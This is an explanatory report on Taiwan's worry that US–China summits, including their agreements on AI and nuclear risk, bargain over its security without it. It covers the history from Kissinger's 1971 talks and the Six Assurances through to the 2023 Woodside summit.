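# Taiwan's fears of US–China agreements on AI and security made without it

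## Taiwan's place in US–China diplomacy since 1971

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23.5 million people off the coast of China. Its official name is the Republic of China (ROC). The People's Republic of China (PRC), the government in Beijing, claims the island as its territory but has never ruled it. The United States has no embassy in Taipei and no treaty obliging it to defend Taiwan, but it supplies most of Taiwan's imported weapons. Taiwan's security also depends heavily on what Beijing believes an American president would do in a war. Taiwan's government therefore has a large stake in meetings between American and Chinese leaders, but it does not take part in them.

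Since 2023, US–China talks have included artificial intelligence and nuclear arms control, alongside trade and arms sales. Taiwanese worry about such talks dates back to 1971 and mostly concerns weapons and official wording.

### Unofficial ties and the one-China policy

The United States recognised the ROC as the government of China until the end of 1978. On 1 January 1979 it switched recognition to Beijing, and it has since dealt with Taiwan through the American Institute in Taiwan, a nominally private body that does most of what an embassy does. One official told ADST (2015), an oral-history archive for American diplomats, that his main task from September 1977 had been to find a way to maintain every necessary relationship with Taiwan without any official American presence there. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, the US law that governs these unofficial ties, provides for supplying Taiwan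 with defensive arms.

Beijing and Washington mean different things by "one China". Beijing's one-China principle is that Taiwan is part of China and that the PRC is the sole legal government of the whole. Under its one-China policy, Washington recognises Beijing as China's government and acknowledges, without endorsing, its claim to Taiwan. According to the Brookings Institution's *The role of diplomacy in US management of cross-Strait relations*, American officials customarily add that they oppose unilateral changes to the status quo by either side, do not support Taiwan independence, and expect the two sides to settle their differences peacefully and in a way acceptable to the people on Taiwan. They take no position on what the settlement should be.

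US policy toward Taiwan rests on the Taiwan Relations Act, the Six Assurances that the Reagan administration gave Taipei in 1982, and three US–China joint communiqués, issued in 1972, 1978 (effective 1979) and 1982. The communiqués are not treaties, so the Senate does not vote on them, and a president can reinterpret them while answering a reporter's question.

Taiwan learns what happened at a summit mostly from readouts, the summaries each government publishes, and from whatever American officials tell it in briefings afterwards. Readouts are selective: Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, consists largely of what Xi Jinping told Donald Trump. The two sides' versions can also differ on whether Taiwan came up. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Chinese statements covered Taiwan, but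 the first American readout and the final fact sheet left it out, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026). Even when officials in Taipei compare both versions, they have to guess at what neither includes.

### Abandonment and linkage

A weaker partner may fear abandonment, meaning that its protector will withdraw or bargain away its support. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984, online 2011), the political scientist Glenn Snyder contrasted this with the fear of entrapment, or being dragged into a partner's war. An ally that firmly supports its partner raises its own risk of entrapment, but if it hedges, the partner fears abandonment. Snyder argued that this choice interacts with the choice between firmness and conciliation toward the opponent. A protector that conciliates the common adversary may well lower the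 risk of war, but it also gives its partner reason to wonder what the protector conceded and whose interests it sacrificed.

Taiwan has no formal alliance with the United States and must rely mostly on American statements, so small changes in those statements matter more to Taipei than they would to Japan. The United States, in turn, fears entrapment, or being drawn into a war over Taiwan. Trump expressed this fear in May 2026 when he complained that Americans were "supposed to travel 9,500 miles to fight a war". The Brookings brief warns against Taiwanese overconfidence that America would help in all circumstances, but presents the spread of Taiwanese doubt about American reliability (*yi mei lun* in Mandarin) as the greater concern. People who expect to be abandoned may see less point in paying for defence, and may come to think that unification on Beijing's terms is the only option left.

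US–China talks on other subjects could hurt Taiwan through linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on a concession on another. If Washington badly wants an agreement on trade or nuclear risk, Beijing can ask for a statement about Taiwan in return.

### "Does not support" and "opposes"

The statement Beijing most wants from the United States is that it "opposes" Taiwan independence. The established US wording is that it "does not support" independence. China has asked the Trump administration to make the change, according to Bloomberg's *Xi Pushes Trump to Oppose Taiwan Independence in Major Shift* (2025). That report relies on one unnamed person, but Taiwan's deputy foreign minister described the same Chinese push after the September 2026 summit, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

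| | "Does not support" | "Opposes" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose wording | Established US formula | What Beijing wants Washington to say |
| What it commits Washington to | Withholding its backing from independence | Taking a stand against independence |
| Effect on neutrality about the outcome | Leaves it intact | Rules out one outcome, even a peaceful and agreed one |

Washington already opposes unilateral changes to the status quo by either side, including a sudden declaration of independence by Taipei, so stating that it "opposes" Taiwan's independence would add little on that point. But it would end American neutrality on how the dispute is resolved, and would do so in Beijing's favor unless Washington also opposed unification.

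A 2026 opinion article in the Taipei Times argued that the real danger was Trump trading away a single word in a communiqué and persuading himself that nothing important had changed. The Heritage Foundation's *Opposing Taiwan Independence Would Increase Risks of War* argues that an American statement against independence would validate an invented threat and help Beijing cast Taiwan as the aggressor, because none of Taiwan's sitting parties supports declaring independence. The Brookings analyst expected the concession to invite further demands and to unsettle American allies as well as Taipei.

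There are reasons to discount these forecasts somewhat. US arms sales to Taiwan grew even though the United States pledged in the 1982 communiqué to reduce them, so US conduct does not always follow diplomatic wording. Not all Taiwanese politicians object, either. Analysts at the Foreign Policy Research Institute reported that Cheng Li-wun, who chairs the opposition Kuomintang (KMT), read Trump's comments in May 2026 as opposition to independence and called them a "relatively positive first step".

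Still, both governments behave as if the words matter. In February 2025 the State Department deleted "we do not support Taiwan independence" from an online fact sheet, and Beijing publicly rebuked it (Al Yahyai 2025, *China accuses US of backpedalling on Taiwan independence*). Some months later the department took down the whole fact sheet. The old wording has survived so far. Trump told Xi at their November meeting in Shenzhen that the United States "does not support" independence, according to a Xinhua account relayed in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026).

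### Kissinger and Nixon, 1971–72

That formula, which Taipei now hopes Washington will keep, appears in the American records of 1971 as a secret assurance to Beijing.

Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, flew to Beijing in secret on 9 July 1971. Nixon wanted a presidential visit to China, help in getting out of the Vietnam War, and a relationship with China that would worry the Soviet Union. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, wanted to discuss Taiwan first. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day, Kissinger replied that two-thirds of the American forces on Taiwan were there because of the war in Indochina and would leave soon after it ended. The remaining third would begin to shrink as relations with Beijing improved. He said the United States was not advocating "two Chinas" or "one China, one Taiwan", and that Taiwan's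 political future would probably evolve in the direction Zhou had described. When Zhou asked about the Taiwan independence movement, Kissinger answered, "We would not support this." Zhou repeated the words and said he attached great importance to them.

Kissinger also told Zhou that the troop decisions were Nixon's own and that neither the bureaucracy nor Congress had yet discussed them. The next day the two men considered whether to tape a summary of their views. Kissinger was wary of any public use of it. He explained, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 10 July, that between the two of them "it is possible to do more privately than we can say publicly."

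Kissinger did withhold some concessions. He told Zhou that the US could not formally recognise Beijing within the next year and a half, and that he hoped any change in Taiwan's position would be peaceful. But the trade is fairly plain in his 14 July report to Nixon, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. He wrote that when Zhou asked whether he was linking Taiwan to Indochina, he said yes, and Zhou did not object. Kissinger had told Zhou that he was mentioning the troop withdrawal as information, not as a condition. Even so, Beijing now had a reason to help end the Vietnam War, because ending it would mean fewer American soldiers on Taiwan.

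Arms control came up in the same 1971 talks. Kissinger offered to discuss agreements on accidental war like those he was then negotiating with Moscow. Zhou replied that the Americans could raise this whenever they wished and, at least in Kissinger's account, set no conditions. When Kissinger then offered an agreement renouncing the use of force, Zhou said it was linked to Taiwan.

Nixon went further in person on 22 February 1972, when he gave Zhou five principles, recorded in the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Richard Nixon and Zhou Enlai*. The first began, "There is one China, and Taiwan is a part of China." Nixon said American officials would stop saying that Taiwan's status was undetermined, if he could control his bureaucracy. He said the United States had not supported any independence movement and would not do so, and would discourage Japan from moving into Taiwan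 as American forces left. It would also support any peaceful resolution that could be worked out and seek normal relations with Beijing.

Nixon told Zhou that his difficulty was what the two governments would say about all this, because he needed language that would not let opponents at home charge that he had gone to Beijing and "sold Taiwan down the river". The Shanghai Communiqué, issued at the end of the visit, gave him that language. In it, the United States only *acknowledged* what Chinese on both sides of the strait held about one China. The Diplomat's *What Did Nixon Promise China About Taiwan* (2022) compares the communiqué with Nixon's private words and finds that the private words went much further. On 25 February, Kissinger thanked Zhou for language that would help Nixon mollify his domestic critics, according to the archive summary of the *Memorandum of Conversation, Beijing,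 February 25, 1972*.

Washington did not consult Taipei about the July trip, which Nixon had ordered Kissinger to keep secret until it was over. Nixon later promised Zhou that only the people at the table and one general, Alexander Haig, would see the transcript of their talks; his secretary of state, William Rogers, would get an edited memorandum. The public in Taiwan could not read the assurances until Washington declassified them decades later.

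An early consequence came in October 1971, when the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing. Recognition took longer than Kissinger had forecast. He had told Zhou that the political question could be settled early in Nixon's second term, but Nixon resigned in 1974 without settling it. The historian Nancy Bernkopf Tucker has argued that admiring accounts of the opening to China hide its costs, especially to America's relations with Taiwan. The transcripts support her at least to the extent that they show Nixon deliberately going much further on Taiwan in private than in public.

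### Carter, 1978

President Jimmy Carter wanted to complete the normalization of relations with Beijing that Nixon had begun, and arms control helped set his timetable. The administration expected a hard Senate fight in 1979 over SALT, the nuclear arms limitation treaty with the Soviet Union, so Secretary of State Cyrus Vance proposed recognizing Beijing first. Carter agreed to aim for mid-December 1978. According to the State Department's summary of the negotiations, Leonard Woodcock, the American envoy in Beijing, worked through a private channel codenamed "Voyager" that bypassed all but a few senior officials.

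Taipei had about seven hours' notice before the United States announced in December 1978 that it would recognize Beijing. On the morning of 15 December, Washington time, a superior told Harvey Feldman, who ran the State Department's office for ROC affairs, to telephone Leonard Unger, the American ambassador in Taipei, as Feldman recalled in American Diplomacy's *ADST Links for February 2019* (2019). It was already night in Taiwan, and Unger was at the American Chamber of Commerce Christmas party, according to a colleague's recollection in ADST's *The U.S. Recognizes Communist China, Not Taiwan, January 1, 1979* (2013). The Taipei Times' *Taiwan in Time* (2016) reports that he tracked President Chiang Ching-kuo to his residence and persuaded aides to wake him. The seven-hour figure comes from a critic of the decision, the Heritage Foundation's *The China Decision and the Future of Taiwan*,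 but it fits the other accounts.

In *Backchannel Message From Secretary of State Vance and the President's Assistant*, Vance and Brzezinski instructed Unger to tell Chiang that Carter would announce the change at 10 a.m. Taipei time. On 1 January Washington would end diplomatic relations and give one year's notice that it was terminating the 1954 defence treaty. Carter would honour arms requests he had already approved, and after the transition year Taiwan could again buy "carefully selected defensive weapons". The message also contained a "solemn assurance" that the United States was "not abandoning" its interest in the region's peace and security.

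By its own standards, the Carter administration had protected some of Taiwan's interests. American officials had come away from earlier talks impressed that China tacitly accepted continued arms sales, which are still the main material support Taiwan gets. But President Chiang Ching-kuo had no chance to argue for more or to prepare his public. The joint communiqué by which the United States ended its recognition of Taiwan also reaffirmed, in a line carried over from 1972, that neither government was "prepared to negotiate on behalf of any third party".

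Lee (1999) recounts in *U.S. Establishes Diplomatic Relations with PRC* that Chiang protested in the strongest terms and halted the elections then under way. When Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher arrived with an American delegation to discuss the new arrangements, a crowd trapped the delegation's cars for over an hour and pelted them with eggs, mud and paint. Time's *Disgruntlement and protest over derecognition* reported that American officials suspected Chiang's government of condoning the attack.

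The reaction in the United States helped Taiwan more. Time's *Conservatives campaign against the U.S. deal with Peking* quoted one Republican congressman who called the decision "an act of treachery", and reported that Ronald Reagan, then seeking the presidency, had cabled his regret to Chiang. Within months Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which included commitments that Carter's communiqué did not contain. The act allowed Taiwan's friends in Washington to limit the effects of an agreement they had been unable to stop because they did not know about it.

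### Clinton, 1998

President Bill Clinton spoke briefly about Taiwan at a roundtable in Shanghai in 1998, during a long state visit meant to build what his administration called a "constructive strategic partnership" with China. Earlier in the trip, on 26 June, he had told reporters that there would be "no change in our position one way or the other on this trip" (White House, *Transcript*, 1998).

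Four days later, a professor from Fudan University mentioned Taiwan among the disagreements between the two countries. Clinton replied that he had had the chance to reiterate US policy: "we don't support independence for Taiwan, or two Chinas, or one Taiwan/one China" (Clinton 1998, *Remarks in a Roundtable Discussion on Shaping China for the 21st Century*). He added that Taiwan should not belong to any organisation that requires statehood. These positions became known as the "Three Nos". Clinton called the policy consistent and said that any settlement had to be peaceful.

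Whatever American officials may have told Taipei in private, President Clinton said publicly that week that nothing would change. In *Clinton Statement Undermines Taiwan*, Yates (1998), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, wrote that Clinton's statement of the three noes had set off a political firestorm in Taiwan and the United States. He objected that the three noes had always been Beijing's policy. A longer Heritage Foundation paper conceded that they matched Clinton's earlier review of Taiwan policy but argued that they departed from the Taiwan Relations Act and the communiqués.

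Clinton could fairly argue that the content was not new, since Kissinger had given Zhou the first two noes in 1971 and the third was in Clinton's own earlier review. But his critics were also right that a president had now said all three aloud on Chinese soil, and that a later president would find them hard to withdraw without offending Beijing. American officials have since used the phrase "does not support" to show that policy has not changed. Taiwanese officials listen closely for any change in the verb, partly because a concession that one president makes in private or in passing can become the next president's starting point.

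### The meetings since 2023

American and Chinese presidents have met six times since late 2023:

- Woodside, California: Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, 15 November 2023
- Lima, Peru: Biden and Xi, 16 November 2024
- Busan, South Korea: Donald Trump and Xi, 30 October 2025
- Beijing: Trump and Xi, May 2026
- Washington: Trump and Xi, September 2026
- Shenzhen, China: Trump and Xi, 19 November 2026

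## What the Six Assurances promise and how firmly they bind

The Six Assurances came out of a dispute over whether the United States could keep selling arms to Taiwan. Carter recognised Beijing without settling the question, and the Chinese side said it would raise it again.

### The August 1982 communiqué

Talks on arms sales began around October 1981, when President Ronald Reagan met the Chinese premier, Zhao Ziyang, and Secretary of State Alexander Haig met the foreign minister, Huang Hua. Beijing wanted Washington to agree to end all sales "within a certain period of time". Some American officials seem to have been ready to agree to something close to that. One participant in the talks recalled in the Taipei Times having misgivings the following spring about a note for Beijing, because it was hard to see how the United States could legally "cease" arms sales under any circumstances. On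 14 June 1982 a Washington Times columnist quoted a phrase saying sales would "gradually diminish and ultimately cease", and accused Haig of lying to Reagan about the talks.

Reagan refused to end arms sales to Taiwan. According to a copy of the same memoir, China Business Intelligence's *Remembering August 1982 Communique*, he dismissed the risk that Beijing would downgrade relations, and the Chinese negotiators eventually dropped their references to ending the sales.

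The two governments issued the communiqué on 17 August. In it, the United States said it did not seek a long-term policy of arms sales to Taiwan. Sales would not exceed the level of the years since 1979 in quality or quantity, and Washington intended to reduce them gradually, "leading, over a period of time, to a final resolution". China described peaceful reunification as its "fundamental policy".

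The communiqué is vague about how these two sets of statements relate. The American paragraph opens with "having in mind the foregoing statements of both sides", which is weaker than "on condition that". Beijing could therefore read the paragraph as an unconditional promise to cut arms sales, while Washington could read it as one that depended on Chinese restraint. American talking points in the Reagan Library's *Chinese Communique, August 1982 (3 of 3)* (2020), a folder from the files of the White House aide Edwin Meese, mention China's refusal to link the two issues. They claim that the agreement had "enshrined" the peaceful policy anyway.

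### Why Reagan sent assurances to Taipei

Chiang Ching-kuo had five weeks' warning of the 1982 American agreement with Beijing, compared with about seven hours in 1978. On 10 July 1982 Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official, cabled talking points to James Lilley, who headed the American Institute in Taiwan. Press speculation about the talks had alarmed Taipei, and Reagan had authorised Lilley to describe the American position before it reached Beijing. Lilley saw Chiang on 14 July and delivered the points orally, according to the Heritage Foundation's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan and Their Meaning Today*.

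Lilley also had some weapons to offer. The cable, which the American Institute in Taiwan has published in full, listed a military review conference, an extension of the F-5E fighter production line, and the transfer of the first 23 of 66 F-104G fighters that Washington was buying from West Germany. Lilley was to say that the proposed ceiling on sales would still allow more than Taiwan had received over the previous 18 months. The United States would use its own intelligence to monitor Chinese military production and deployment, and would brief Taipei on what it learned. Any significant Chinese move toward hostility would "invalidate" the understanding on arms. Eagleburger asked Chiang to keep all of this secret.

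Accounts differ on who thought of the six points. *President Reagan's Six Assurances (1982)*, from the Taiwanese-American lobby group FAPA, credits Taiwan's government with proposing them as guidelines for future relations, as does an older compilation, the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan*. The cable presents them as American talking points about what Washington had and had not conceded. Both could be true, since Taipei may have supplied the list and Eagleburger the wording. The difference matters a little for interpretation, because guidelines apply to future conduct, while a report on negotiations describes what has already happened.

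### Reagan's memorandum

On the day of the communiqué, Reagan also signed a short internal memorandum on how his government should interpret it. The memo stayed secret until John Bolton, then national security adviser, declassified it on 30 August 2019, as the Global Taiwan Institute's *Reagan's Memo and its Prequel on Arms Sales to Taiwan* recounts.

Reagan's memorandum stated explicitly a condition that the communiqué only hinted at. He wrote that American willingness to reduce arms sales was "conditioned absolutely" on China's continued commitment to a peaceful solution, and he called this link "a permanent imperative of U.S. foreign policy". The memorandum, which appears as a note to the American Institute in Taiwan's *U.S.-PRC Joint Communique (1982)*, also said that the quality and quantity of arms were to depend entirely on the threat from China, and that Washington would maintain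 Taiwan's defence capability "relative to that of the PRC".

Under that standard, a Chinese military build-up calls for more arms to Taiwan, despite the communiqué's language on gradual reduction. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China 201 Taiwan Policy Framework* (2026) reports that later administrations have reasoned similarly, holding that sales had to continue because China had failed to reduce the threat and had at times increased it.

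Reagan's public statement was corrected in a similar way. Secretary of State George Shultz, Haig's successor, sent him a draft on 15 August stating that arms sales would continue in accordance with the policy set out in the communiqué. Two days later, the White House released a version stating that they would continue in accordance with the Taiwan Relations Act, and with the full expectation that China's approach would stay peaceful. Both texts are in the Reagan Library folder.

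The memorandum has limits as a guarantee. Beijing never agreed to it. Although Reagan called it permanent, it is a president's instruction to his own officials, and a later president can withdraw or ignore it.

### The six statements in three versions

Taipei wanted to tell its public about the assurances, so Shultz sent Lilley a reworded set on 17 August for Taiwan's government to release. Taipei had to describe the points as its own understanding, "based on information received through appropriate channels", and not link them to Reagan. John Holdridge, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, included the same points in his Senate testimony that day without calling them assurances or mentioning that Chiang had already heard them.

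For nearly 38 years that testimony was the only official American text in public, until the State Department published both cables in 2020. David Stilwell, then Holdridge's successor at the State Department, presented them in a speech to the Heritage Foundation, as reported in Hong Kong Free Press' *US signals strengthening of relations with Taiwan in response to bellicose Beijing* (2020). The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026) sets the three versions side by side:

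| Subject | Eagleburger cable, for Lilley to tell Chiang | Shultz cable, for Taiwan to publish | Holdridge, to the Senate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End date for arms sales | "have not agreed to set a date certain" | "has not agreed to set a date" | "did not agree to set a date certain" |
| Consulting Beijing on arms sales | "have not agreed to prior consultation" | "has not agreed to consult" | Nobody should infer agreement to "prior consultations" |
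| Mediation | "have not agreed on any mediation role" | "will not play any mediation role" | "see no mediation role" |
| Taiwan Relations Act | "have not agreed to revise" it | "has not agreed to revise" it | "no plans to seek" revisions |
| Sovereignty over Taiwan | "have not agreed to take any position" | "has not altered its position" | "no change in our longstanding position" |
| Pressing Taiwan to negotiate | "will never do so" | "will not exert pressure" | Will not "attempt to exert pressure" |

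Washington assured Taiwan that it had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales, which was Beijing's main demand. Eagleburger told Lilley that Washington had not even affirmed ending sales as an ultimate goal, although the phrase "final resolution" in the communiqué comes close to doing so. A president can honour this assurance and still approve no sales for years, because delaying sales doesn't set a date for ending them.

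In one of the Assurances, the United States said it had not agreed to consult Beijing before selling arms to Taiwan. Most of the current argument over the Assurances concerns this one.

Eagleburger reported only that Washington had not agreed to mediate between Taipei and Beijing, whereas Shultz promised that it would not do so. Shultz's wording would rule out an American president offering to broker a settlement, even one who believed it would help both sides.

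**No revision of the Taiwan Relations Act.** Only Congress can amend a statute, so a president cannot revise one by agreement with a foreign government. Reagan could, however, promise that he had not agreed to ask Congress for changes, and Holdridge's version comes closest to that promise.

**No change on sovereignty.** Eagleburger's wording is the clearest of the three because Chiang could tell from it that the United States had not agreed to take a position on sovereignty. Shultz wrote that the position had not changed, without saying what it was. He told Lilley to explain, if asked, that Washington had always used this terminology in public.

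With no official text to check, some writers came to believe that Reagan had promised never to formally recognise Chinese sovereignty over Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service found this claim in House resolutions introduced in seven Congresses, but no official version of the assurances contains such a promise.

None of the Six Assurances mentions independence. A president who said he "opposes" it could still claim to have taken no position on who holds sovereignty over Taiwan now. Critics could reasonably disagree, but the wording of the Assurances does not settle the dispute.

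The promise not to pressure Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing is the firmest of the six. All three versions put it in the future tense, and Eagleburger's includes the word "never". He added that Beijing had not asked for such pressure, so Reagan gave up nothing in the talks by making the promise.

### "Has not agreed" and "will not"

In July 1982, Lilley told Chiang what Washington had not agreed to so far. If Reagan had agreed with Beijing the following spring on a date to end arms sales, Chiang would have had good reason to feel cheated, but Lilley's statement would still have been true. "We will never do so" is a promise about the future, so American pressure on Taipei to negotiate with Beijing in any later year would break it.

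By the Congressional Research Service's count, Eagleburger put one of the six assurances in the future tense and Shultz put two, while three of Holdridge's look forward. On the strictest reading, Washington made Chiang only one promise about its future conduct, and the other five assurances described its position at the time.

That reading fits poorly with the occasion. Chiang wanted to know whether the United States would keep arming Taiwan, and Reagan had sent Lilley to calm him. The talking points closed with a "final assurance" that arms sales "will continue", and they promised no fundamental change in how Washington would supply Taiwan's defence. A listener would reasonably have taken the six points to describe how the United States meant to behave.

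Repetition has also changed what the Assurances mean. An official who reaffirms them in 2026 is presumably telling Taiwan that the United States still has not agreed to consult Beijing on arms sales. Taipei values each reaffirmation partly because it confirms that this is still true. But saying that Washington has not agreed to something leaves it free to agree later.

### Is talking to Xi about arms sales "consulting"?

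The assurance on consultation can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, Washington told Taipei that it had not agreed to consult Beijing before selling arms, but it remained free to do so. On the broad reading, Washington promised not to consult Beijing before deciding on a sale. FAPA's version, in which the United States "would not consult with China in advance", fits the broad reading, and news reports often describe the assurance in similar terms.

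The text and the setting both support the narrow reading. When Lilley delivered the assurance, the United States was negotiating with Beijing over the level of arms sales to Taiwan, and it later published the result as a joint communiqué. Reagan therefore cannot have meant that Americans would never discuss the subject with Chinese officials.

Those who prefer the broad reading can argue from the assurance's purpose, since denying Beijing a *right* to be consulted does little for Taiwan if presidents consult it voluntarily. The talking points in the Reagan Library folder give this reading some support, because they describe the United States as having refused to agree to any consultations on "future sales". The Americans therefore had later sales in mind, but they had refused only to agree to consultations, which is different from promising not to hold them.

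The question became urgent in 2026, after Trump talked to Xi about Taiwan in Beijing and publicly dismissed the Assurances. In June Michael DeSombre, the State Department's top official for East Asia, told a House committee that Beijing was "constantly talking to us" about its wish for arms sales to Taiwan to stop. He said this was always under discussion and "not in any way a deviation from the Six Assurances". *Trump backs 'Six Assurances' to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline* (Sim, 2026), which reports his testimony, adds that he gave no date for approving the stalled arms package, worth about $14 billion.

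DeSombre's defence works when Chinese leaders complain about arms sales, as they do at nearly every meeting, and the American side only listens, because listening is not consultation. It works less well if a president asks Xi what he thinks of a particular package before deciding on it, because that is what "prior consultation" ordinarily means. If the president offers to hold up a package in return for something else, he is bargaining, which goes further than consultation.

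Reagan's government faced a small test of this assurance in August 1982, when China asked it to delay notifying Congress about the F-5E fighters, arguing that waiting would improve the atmosphere. Shultz told Reagan that a delay might be technically feasible but that considerations in Washington ruled it out, and that the notification would go to Congress before its recess. This response seems a better guide to what the assurance meant in practice than its verb tenses. It suggests judging the assurance by whether a Chinese objection changed the content or timing of a sale, though outsiders can rarely establish this because a president can always give another reason for waiting.

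### Legal force

The Six Assurances are statements by the executive branch. The Senate never voted on them as a treaty, and Reagan did not sign an agreement with Taiwan. Until 2020, administrations named only the communiqués and the Taiwan Relations Act as foundations of the one-China policy. Since then, they have also included the Assurances.

Congress has endorsed the Six Assurances repeatedly. In 2016 the House (16 May) and the Senate (6 July) passed a concurrent resolution that called the Taiwan Relations Act and the Assurances cornerstones of US relations with Taiwan, and urged the president to affirm the Assurances "publicly, proactively, and consistently". A concurrent resolution does not go to the president for signature or have the force of law. Since 2017 Congress has also mentioned the Assurances in 11 laws, 9 of them annual defence authorisation acts, according to the Congressional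 Research Service.

Most of the provisions in these 11 laws express only the "sense of Congress", which is an opinion and imposes no duty. Three of the laws go further and declare it US policy to reinforce or enforce American commitments to Taiwan consistently with the Assurances. None of the 11 resolves whether "has not agreed" also covers the future, so a president could read the phrase as covering only the past and still claim to be following all of them.

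The Taiwan Relations Act gives Taiwan stronger legal language. Section 3(a) provides that the United States will make available the defence articles and services that Taiwan needs to defend itself. Under Section 3(b), the president and Congress determine the nature and quantity of these articles and services "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan".

The word "solely" in section 3(b) limits the grounds on which a president can decide arms sales, which the assurance on consultation does not do. A president may discuss arms with Xi without violating section 3(b), but if he then withholds weapons to win a trade deal or an agreement on AI, he is deciding on a ground that the statute excludes. Reagan's officials were careful in 1982 because a fixed ceiling on sales, agreed with Beijing, would have been difficult to reconcile with a law based on Taiwan's needs. The U.S.-China Economic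 and Security Review Commission recounts that Holdridge testified that Washington had refused to commit to ending sales, since the amount it sold had to depend on Taiwan's needs. He argued that a peaceful Chinese policy would lower those needs.

Section 3(b) is still weaker in practice than it looks. It leaves the judgement to the president and Congress and sets no deadline. A president who holds back a package can say that Taiwan's needs are under review, or that another system would serve it better, and it would be very hard to prove that Beijing was the real reason. The Act at least gives his critics in Congress a legal standard to hold him to, which the Assurances, a set of statements from 1982, do not.

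### Bills to write the Assurances into law

Congress's record of the *Six Assurances to Taiwan Act* (2025) shows that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced the bill in the House in May 2025 with members of both parties. That September the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it as part of a larger State Department bill, the Taipei Times reported. Senators John Curtis and Jeff Merkley introduced a Senate version in November.

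The policy statement in the Senate text of the *Six Assurances to Taiwan Act* (2025) would change less than its title suggests. It declares that the United States "did not agree" to set an end date for arms sales to Taiwan or to consult Beijing on them "in the context of the 1982 Joint Communique". Four of the six points are written entirely in the past tense, and only the points on mediation and on pressuring Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing cover future conduct.

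The procedure attached to that statement would matter more. Before taking any of five actions, the president would have to notify Congress and explain why:

- pausing or ending the supply of defensive arms to Taiwan
- negotiating with Beijing about those arms
- mediating between Taiwan and Beijing over sovereignty
- changing the US position on sovereignty
- pressing Taiwan to negotiate

The president would then have to wait 30 days, or 60 in high summer, unless Congress approved sooner. To stop him after that, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution of disapproval. He could veto it, so opponents would in practice need two-thirds of both chambers. The waiting period is probably the more useful part for Taiwan, because it would bar a president from striking a bargain over the island before Congress knew that talks were under way, as Nixon and Kissinger did.

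The drafters used "negotiate" in the second item, where Eagleburger and Shultz had referred to consultation. A president could say that he had discussed a package with Xi without negotiating over it, much as DeSombre distinguished discussion from consultation. Similarly, an administration can delay approving a sale without announcing a pause. A president might also object that Congress cannot tell him what to discuss with a foreign leader, given his constitutional role in diplomacy.

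In June 2026, Krishnamoorthi also tried to add the bill to the annual defence act through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment was narrower than the Senate bill in one respect, because during the waiting period it would bar officials only from spending appropriated money on the action, not from taking it at all. It might therefore not have covered a change of wording spoken at a summit, which costs almost nothing.

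Neither route had produced a law by the summer. The House passed its defence bill in July, largely along party lines, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). In August the Congressional Research Service still described the Six Assurances to Taiwan Act as a proposal. Lawmakers have continued to issue declarations. In May 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, and two Democrats backed a resolution reaffirming the Act and the Assurances, according to the committee's *Chairman Moolenaar Leads Bipartisan Effort to Reaffirm U.S. Commitment to Taiwan* (2026).

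The defence act may still offer a way to write the Assurances into law. Its December text, the U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a State Department authorisation, and the House committee attached the Assurances to a bill of that type in 2025.

### Subjects the Assurances do not cover

Reagan's officials wrote the Assurances to deal with one communiqué, and the six points follow its subject matter. None of them mentions artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons or semiconductors, and the bills in Congress would not add these subjects.

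This leaves room for agreements that hurt Taiwan without breaching the assurances. Hypothetically, Washington could let China buy more advanced chips in return for a promise on AI safety, and some of those chips might improve the forces that threaten Taiwan. It could accept limits on military AI that apply to drones Taiwan was counting on. In a nuclear agreement, it could promise restraint in the western Pacific that made American intervention less likely. If Beijing asked for slower arms sales as a condition of any of these agreements, a president could comply without setting a date for ending the sales, and on the narrow reading he would not have agreed to consult anyone. Section 3(b) would be a better ground for complaint, but only if someone could show why he had delayed the sales.

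Taipei also has no assurance that Washington will consult *it*. Eagleburger promised Chiang intelligence briefings on the Chinese military, but he did not include them among the six points, and he made no similar promise about American diplomacy. The Senate bill comes closest, in a passage that calls any negotiated settlement of Taiwan's status unacceptable without the consent of both sides of the strait, but the passage is a nonbinding sense of Congress and covers only Taiwan's status. An American president could make an agreement with Xi on AI or nuclear weapons without telling Taiwan's government beforehand and still keep all six of Reagan's assurances.

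## The Woodside summit of 2023 and how Taiwan read it

On 15 November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met for four hours at the Filoli estate in Woodside, California, and reached their first agreement on AI, a small one that their governments would hold talks on its risks. The meeting was their first in a year and took place alongside the San Francisco summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. Taiwan is a full member of APEC, but Chinese objections keep its president away from the leaders' meeting. FAPA's *Biden Stresses Taiwan Strait Peace and “Status Quo” at Xi Meeting* (2023) notes that Morris Chang, founder of the chipmaker TSMC, went as President Tsai Ing-wen's envoy. Taiwan had no representative at the Biden–Xi meeting in Woodside.

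### What Biden and Xi agreed

The two governments described the AI agreement in similar terms. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and to improve AI safety through government talks. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists "China-U.S. government talks on AI" among the dialogues the presidents agreed to promote. Neither readout gives a date or an agenda for the talks or connects AI with weapons.

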